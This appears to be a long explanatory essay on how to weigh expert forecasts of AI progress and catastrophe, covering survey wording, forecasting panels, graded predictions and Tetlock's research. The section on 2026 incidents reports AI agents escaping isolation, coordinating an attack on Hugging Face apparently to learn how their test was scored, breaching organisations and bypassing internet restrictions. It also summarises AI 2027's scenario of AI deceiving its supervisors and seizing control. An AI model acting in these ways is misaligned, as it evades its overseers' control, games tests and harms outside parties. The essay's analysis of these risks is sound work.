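| Cause and period named in the question | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% |
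| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, at any time | 10% |

The 10% is odd because any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI would also be caused by AI advances, so the third event can't be more likely than the first. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who got the third question were more worried to begin with, and the same difference appeared in 2022. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

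The difference may be smaller than a doubling suggests, because people favour round numbers. If many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. For the same reason, it would be rash to read the 10% from December 2024 as a doubling of concern since 2023 without checking that both questions were worded the same way.

None of the three questions measures the chance of losing control. The third covers only losses of control that end in extinction or in permanent and severe disempowerment. A respondent who expects people to lose control of AI for ten years and then regain it should not count that case. The question doesn't say how sudden the loss has to be, so a respondent who thinks control could slip away gradually, through people's growing dependence on AI, might or might not count that.

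Press coverage soon dropped the distinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but that number came from the questions that did not mention control. Like Aaron Scher's summary of the latest round, the article also left out disempowerment.

### How phrasing moves the dates

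Wording affects dates even more. Grace's team asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and if anything the date for occupations should come first.

| Round | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
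|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast for tasks moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but asking about occupations instead of tasks within one survey moved the answer by 69 years. In the latest round that gap was 56 years. Respondents may picture software when they read "task" and a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as a warning about such surveys, but it describes the task milestone as doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That standard is much easier than the one Grace's team used and would make the gap look reasonable.

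The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to draw a curve through each person's three points and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps call for judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so an analyst who averages the curves would report 2047. An analyst who uses the middle researcher's even-odds date would report a later year, because that researcher gives only a 40% chance by 2047.

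Earlier surveys give little reason to treat any of these dates as stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. A new group surveyed that year gave 2060, but for a slightly easier milestone that required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks.

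Some specialists say human-level AI already exists when the definition is easier to meet. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22% said artificial general intelligence exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll was small, but it illustrates that two surveys about "human-level" AI may use different definitions of the term.

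### Tools that people can switch off, or agents that they can't

AI Impacts measures how worried researchers are, but its figures don't show why they differ. Severin Field, then at a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, ran a survey to look for reasons and reported it in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers among them came from his own fellowship.

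Field drew up nine statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews, and asked people how far they agreed with each. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe was overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

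Specialists still disagree about the off switch, which Fred Baker offered as reassurance in 2006. Of Field's respondents, 35% agreed that people can always turn AI off. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Every average that Field gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

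The clusters are also less distinct than their names suggest. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

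Field argues that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. He asked participants about four of its ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that had divided the participants in 2023. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) Scalable oversight means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 58% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

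Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried, but the links were mostly weak. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that AI can always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Even a strong link wouldn't show that learning the arguments makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read them. In an experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, including Bill Joy's essay on self-copying machines and an ordinary news article that didn't mention catastrophe. None clearly changed people's views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 project spent 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their minds either.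 Ignorance therefore can't explain their scepticism, though it may explain some of the scepticism in the field at large.

Respondents also criticised the arguments. One wrote that a text forecasting AI progress from trends in computing power made the same mistake as Ray Kurzweil's books, assuming that enough transistors would produce human-level intelligence. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, though safety researchers were more likely to agree. Someone who doubts that existing methods are enough can accept the arguments in the safety literature and still think there is plenty of time.

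Researchers' views also appear to vary with where they work. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more because they see systems before release. They may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

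The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to ask the same people precise questions repeatedly. The panel includes leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys members of the public. Many of the panel's questions will resolve within a few years, unlike most of AI Impacts' questions.

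Experts on the panel differ far more among themselves than the typical expert differs from the typical superforecaster. According to figures cited by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Differences between the two groups are often small. In late 2025 the median expert expected the combined capacity of the world's largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86.

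The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that when the two groups disagreed, experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026, that no longer held for at least one important question, which was when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the forecasts as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The contrast between cautious superforecasters and excited experts that the 2022 tournament seemed to invite is therefore too simple.

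### The 23% that was not a probability

The institute described scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that each one best matched the world in 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress, one of the panel's first results, was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the result spread in that form, although the answers did not support that reading.

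The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she is sure that progress will be unremarkable, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. She should answer 23% even though she thinks there is almost no chance of the rapid scenario. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. He should also answer 23%, because that is the average share he expects.

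Readers, including a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post. The corrected text says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. By then others had copied the original, and Wladawsky-Berger's summary from December 2025 still gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

### Harm by 2050 and catastrophe by 2100

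The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts the panel made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 and 15% by 2031.

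The threshold of fifty deaths is low enough that either 737 MAX crash would have met it if AI had been flying the plane. The panel most often expected such harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

The organisers used the 2022 tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe caused by AI, which was the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

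| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| After rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't be combined with the 23% to get an overall forecast. If progress could only be slow or rapid, a 23% chance of rapid progress would give a risk of about 3.8% by 2100, while an expert who gave rapid progress a 2% chance would get about 2.2%. The comparison also doesn't prove that speed alone makes the danger five times greater, since a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation. But panelists on both sides did say that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

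Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts see less danger than the tournament's AI experts did in 2022, when their median was 12% with no assumption about speed. The choice of experts is a simpler explanation than a change in opinion, though opinion may have changed. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, while the tournament recruited many people already involved in effective altruism. Comparing expert forecasts over time therefore requires checking who was surveyed.

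Like the tournament's questions, both of these measure deaths or damage, not loss of control. The first could resolve as yes if a criminal gang used an AI system it fully controlled to shut down a country's hospitals. The 62% is therefore a forecast about accidents, crime and war as much as about runaway machines, and the 2% and 10% again leave out any loss of control that most people survive.

Another recent study has the same limitation. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the threshold for catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The 10% is compatible with the panel's estimate of about 15% by 2031, because the panel's threshold was only 50 deaths.

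The panel's question on democracy is more directly about people's say over their own affairs. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Panelists who expected this argued that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression easier. Citizens would then gradually lose control to their rulers, who might easily control the AI systems themselves.

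### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of the panel's forecasts were out of date within weeks. In November and December 2025, its members predicted the best score AI would achieve on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

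A reader of the institute's post cautioned against making too much of this result, because the set had only 15 problems and each one adds nearly seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, but they had solved three different problems between them, so the new model raised the total by only two. The Forecasting Research Institute still concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as both groups in the 2022 tournament had.

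New data on another question came out while people were still answering it. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person about an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May. Some panelists had already answered by then and others could take the result into account, so the medians combine forecasts made before and after it came out.

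The median expert and the median superforecaster gave an even chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order came close to resolving the forecast, but the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that it did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, so the question remains open.

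The errors about programming matter for the forecasts of catastrophe because the experts gave such different estimates of the danger under slow and rapid progress. If they have been underestimating the pace, by their own figures their overall estimate should move towards the 10% they gave for rapid progress. A test of 15 programming problems can't show how far it should move, since the rapid scenario also requires machines that match the best people at physical work.

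## Dated predictions by AI company leaders, forecasters and sceptics

Panels record their members' probabilities in advance, but most predictions that reach the public come from interviews, essays and posts. A reader can still check one of these by comparing its exact wording, date and threshold with what happened. The dates given in several well-known predictions have passed, and others are close.

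| Who | Prediction | Date | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters | AI automates coding, then reaches superintelligence | 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Not met |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" arrives | Early 2027 | Open |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI is "probably" smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
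| Gary Marcus, scientist and critic of generative AI | Musk's prediction will fail | End of 2025 | Right |
| Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI | AI can do 8 of 10 tasks that Marcus chose | End of 2027 | Open |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Models trained on text never learn a simple fact about tables | Ever | Wrong by 2023 |

Most of these predictions are about how fast AI will improve. Only *AI 2027* also describes people suddenly and permanently losing control, in one of its two endings.

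### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming work in 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence within the year. In the darker ending, AI systems deceive the people supervising them, seize control and kill nearly everyone.

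*AI 2027* follows a timeline that was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than the scenario's. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, and thought it worth working through even if that particular course of events was unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". If the scenario's events don't happen in 2027, that will count against Kokotajlo's original view more than Lifland's, although both are named on a scenario whose title gives the year.

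Kokotajlo had a good record. In 2021 he wrote a similar story about the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten says he got it all right before listing exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, but he had expected this in 2025. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had predicted mid-2024. The rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not happen. This verdict is a friendly one, since the blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*.

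The group, now called the AI Futures Project, graded its own 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
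| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors graded their own predictions, which can lead to leniency, but they avoided it in the main figure. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median 84%. They chose a figure lower than both because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would have counted for too much. They also admitted that one passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when they published it.

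Another grade depends on which curve the forecasters compared progress with, and an outsider might have chosen differently. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had shown readers, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the curve that readers saw.

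In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress from 65% to between 70 and 90% of the predicted pace. Unlike the earlier estimate, the new one leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well. Progress may have sped up, but the higher estimate doesn't establish that it did.

The authors also listed misses. The story had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would be thinking about AI. They wondered afterwards whether they should have used a different survey to measure this. That is understandable, but futurists have often reconsidered their measures after a miss. AI also sped up AI research much less than they had predicted. One of the authors, answering questions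 at Second Thoughts, said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, not because progress since then had been slow.

They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments. This is clearer than before, when some of them had allowed for such slowdowns and others had not, but it will make their next forecasts harder to grade. If automated coding arrives late and governments or companies have held development back, nobody will be able to tell how much of the delay to count as a forecasting error.

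Their method also keeps the scenario's events fixed and adjusts only their pace. That is reasonable for revenue or coding, but it provides hardly any evidence about how the scenario ends, because none of the graded measures tracks whether people can still correct or stop AI systems. Benchmark scores are also a weak guide to when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's timelines differ from those of the company Mechanize largely because the two disagree about how much benchmarks mean, so they could expect the same scores and still expect human-level AI at quite different times.

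### Amodei's 90%

In an interview on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Many people later quoted the second statement as a forecast, but no outcome could have proved it wrong, because he said "may". The first statement gives a deadline and a percentage but doesn't specify whose code he meant.

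If Amodei meant all code, the prediction failed by a wide margin. Developers at more than 500 organisations told DX (2026), which measures programmers' productivity, that AI had written about 30% of the code they merged (added to their team's shared product) in the first quarter of 2026. TUN's *AI Now Writes Nearly One-Third of New Code, Global Study Finds* reports a study in Science which found that programmers in the United States had used AI for about a third of new functions by the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke. The two figures measure different things, and developers may misjudge their own share, but both are far below 90%.

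The most charitable reading of Amodei's prediction is that he meant code at Anthropic. Seven months after he made it, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff that AI was writing about half of the company's merged code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had just told another interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed he said it held on many teams, "not uniformly".

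Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders had put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the stricter figure conservative because its system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other means.

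Even at Amodei's own company, Claude's share had apparently not reached 90% by the usual measure eight months after his deadline. He was still right about something important, since few people in March 2025 would have expected that share to pass 80% within 14 months. The Redwood author suggests reading his prediction as about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That gives him a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but far from disastrous.

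Amodei's handling of his missed forecast is more troubling than the miss. The Redwood author points out that Amodei has an incentive to suggest that his forecast came true and that AI is advancing quickly, and recommends trusting Anthropic's precise written claims over his offhand remarks. The Redwood author has no obvious reason to play AI down, having estimated in the same article a chance of about 20% that misaligned AI takes over within ten years.

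A high share of code written by AI is also weaker evidence of progress than it seems. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have written, so the share can rise much faster than useful output. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain.

Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, using its own more exact definition. Amodei allowed more time in the March 2025 interview, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or perhaps four years. His forecast extends to 2029, so it would remain open if early 2027 passed without powerful AI.

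### Two sceptics

In 2024, Musk told an interviewer that AI would probably be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts whose dates had passed, judges Musk's prediction mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. By the end of 2025, AI models could beat most people at mathematics but still failed at things a child can do. Marcus was right, though he had chosen a prediction that was easy to bet against, much as Bryan Caplan did with his bets.

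His bet with Brundage is a better test because both men agreed the terms. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

- four that an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of a new film;
- two for experts, writing sound legal briefs and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
- four at the limit of human ability, which are Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays, Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

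Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He would then receive $2,000 for a charity of his choice, and if he loses he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes he breaks even only if his chance of winning is at least 10 in 11, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so the bet reveals a lot about Brundage's confidence and very little about Marcus's. (Both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the real prize is the choice of charity.)

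The eight-task threshold strongly favours Marcus. Even if AI masters all six of the easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the hardest four, and at least one of those must be a great book, screenplay or discovery. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, although they thought it nearly certain that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it reliably by 2030. Marcus would win even if AI mastered seven tasks, so a win for him would not necessarily show that AI had stalled.

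The judges will also have a hard job, because they must decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. No fixed standard separates a Pulitzer-quality book from a merely good one. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, but the judges have no role in settling that claim under the terms of the bet.

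On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun predicted that a machine trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. Everyone knows this, he argued, but no text explains it, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, its models could say what would happen to the object and explain why.

In LeCun's defence, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and by then people had discussed his example online. But later models trained only on text can answer such questions too. He wrongly assumed that if people don't bother to write something down, nobody could work it out from what they do write. The table example doesn't settle whether he is right in his broader view that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence.

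### Which way the errors ran

Amodei and Musk expected too much too soon, as did *AI 2027* on most measures, while LeCun expected too little. Marcus has one success and one unresolved bet. These are a few famous predictions, so they can't establish how often either camp is wrong. Unlike a claim that something will never happen, a predicted date that proves too early may be wrong by only a year or two.

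Unlike the company leaders, participants in the 2022 tournament mostly underestimated AI. A forecaster who knew only the leaders' record would move every date later, even though the tournament's record is a reason to move them earlier.

People who answered a 2025 survey on AI expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, according to the AI Futures Project. Customers were evidently willing to pay for tools that still made plenty of mistakes. Futurists have usually expected people to adopt a technology sooner than they did, but this revenue forecast is a reason to be careful with that rule.

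### What the incidents of 2026 show about control

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in February 2026 and found that AI was very good at helping people hack, but it was unclear how well AI could hack without them. Part of the answer came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

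At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

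Control failed in each case, in that AI systems did things their developers had not authorised and had tried to prevent. The failures lasted long enough to affect outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The September incident happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

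The same events also show that people could still stop these systems and take back control. OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and both it and METR published accounts of what happened. The company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After the September incident, it stopped the affected run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. The pause was a large enough sacrifice to suggest that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

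This fits Glenn Ricart's 2006 answer fairly well, since he expected harm that people could recover from. Fred Baker was right that people can shut a system down, but as with the 737 MAX, someone has to know that it needs shutting down. The immune response that Sean Mead predicted did begin, though the September failure suggests that it was incomplete. The sceptics in the 2023 project expected warning signs before AI became deadly, and these incidents look like such signs. The worried participants expected rivalry to make developers careless, and they can cite the badly configured tests as evidence.

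In Stix and colleagues' terms, the incidents look like deviations, with limited harm that people contained. They don't confirm that people have permanently lost control, or that they will, because people corrected and stopped the systems in these cases. They also don't settle the 2023 project's crux about AI autonomy.

The recoveries are less reassuring than they seem because this record, like those of the flash crash and the 737 MAX, includes only failures that somebody noticed. The AI Futures Project had imagined its fictional company becoming secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026. In August, it judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against current AI agents.

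Stopping may also become harder as companies come to depend on their models. Anthropic reports that Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, and that an automated reviewer also checks proposed changes. It adds that a company that pauses alone mostly changes who is in the lead. OpenAI could halt its most capable models in September because its managers were willing to accept the consequences. A company that could no longer do its ordinary work without such models would find the same decision much harder. That dependence would be a gradual loss of control even if every agent stayed within its limits.

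## How to weigh a confident prediction

Most arguments about whether anyone can forecast the distant future rest on anecdotes, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Optimists cite old forecasts that seem to have come true, and pessimists cite famous failures. Philip Tetlock gathered better evidence by asking hundreds of experts for probabilities and then waiting to see what happened.

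### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. For a typical question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to Jason Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound, puts the total at about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably by counting each outcome's rating separately.

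Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years in their field. They did barely better than giving every outcome the same chance, and slightly worse than a simple formula that predicts more of the same. Specialists were no more accurate inside their own field than outside it. They were also too confident. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

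A group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so these results don't prove that expertise is worthless, as people often claim they do. Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect betting record, argues that the questions also made the experts look bad. Tetlock offered only plausible outcomes, so forecasters got no credit for ruling out absurd ones. That is a fair defence against the comparison with random guessing, but it doesn't explain why the formula predicted better than the experts.

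The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought, not in their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one big theory to every subject and often called things certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many sources and were readier to say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat it and sometimes the formula too, though not by much. When events surprised them, the foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds required, and the hedgehogs by only 19%.

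The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs, who rely on a single theory, in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). He argues that a good theory can explain why nobody can predict an event. If people knew a bank run would start tomorrow, they would withdraw their money today. So someone with a single theory about AI, whether alarming or reassuring, may understand one mechanism very well but still be a poor guide to when it will matter.

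An expert's fame is not a reason to trust a prediction either. In Tetlock's study, the better known and more often quoted experts made less reliable guesses, according to Louis Menand's review in The New Yorker, which Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes. Tetlock's explanation is that broadcasters choose confident people with a dramatic story. A producer choosing between someone who is sure of a coup in Saudi Arabia and someone who thinks things will probably stay as they are will usually pick the first. This selection alone would produce the pattern, even if fame did not make anyone a worse forecaster.

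### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Most of the questions in that study were settled within five years. Tetlock also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 a few longer-range questions about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which countries' borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

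| | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, borders | 24% | 27% |

The experts on nuclear weapons clearly beat the others without raising more false alarms. The experts on borders had no advantage, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times faster as forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows well-understood engineering principles, while nobody has comparable principles for secession or border wars. If they are right, specialists may deserve more attention when they forecast what an AI system will be able to do than when they forecast how governments and companies will respond.

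The evidence for this is thin. Only 15 people counted as nuclear experts, they spent about a minute on each country, and many of the questions were easy. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the team's reply to commentators, calls the experts' success the surprise finding, and a surprising result from a small sample may not hold up.

A good record can mislead, as the team's data on nuclear war show. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the experts would have scored worse.

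### Restating the claim

A reader can begin to weigh a confident prediction, whether reassuring or alarming, by rewriting it so that it could turn out to be false. "We can always switch it off" could become "Until the end of 2030, every attempt by a developer to shut down one of its AI systems will succeed within 24 hours." If the speaker rejects every version that could turn out to be false, the original statement predicted very little. The reader also needs a way to find out whether the new version came true, since developers might not report their failures. Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for example, an agency stops collecting the relevant data.

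The period needs care as well. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a century is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 63.4\%$$

If a risk is 1% a year, someone who adds up the years will wrongly say it is 100% over a century, and someone who thinks "the risk is 1%" may say 1% for the whole century. The forecasters in the long-range study tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew. So two people can seem to disagree widely when one is thinking of a year and the other of a century.

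It also helps to write down the chance of every possible outcome, including the dull ones, and check that they add up to 100%. Tetlock once asked experts whether Canada might break up, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Collins reports that the chances they gave to the scenarios added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. Open-minded people can imagine more ways for something to happen, and each becomes more believable as they think about it.

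### Finding the right record

The next step is to find out how past claims about the same kind of thing, over a similar time span, have fared. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 did much better than his forecasts for 2019, so one person's record can change with how far ahead they predict. A record of predicting computer prices is also a poor guide to forecasts about how people will use computers.

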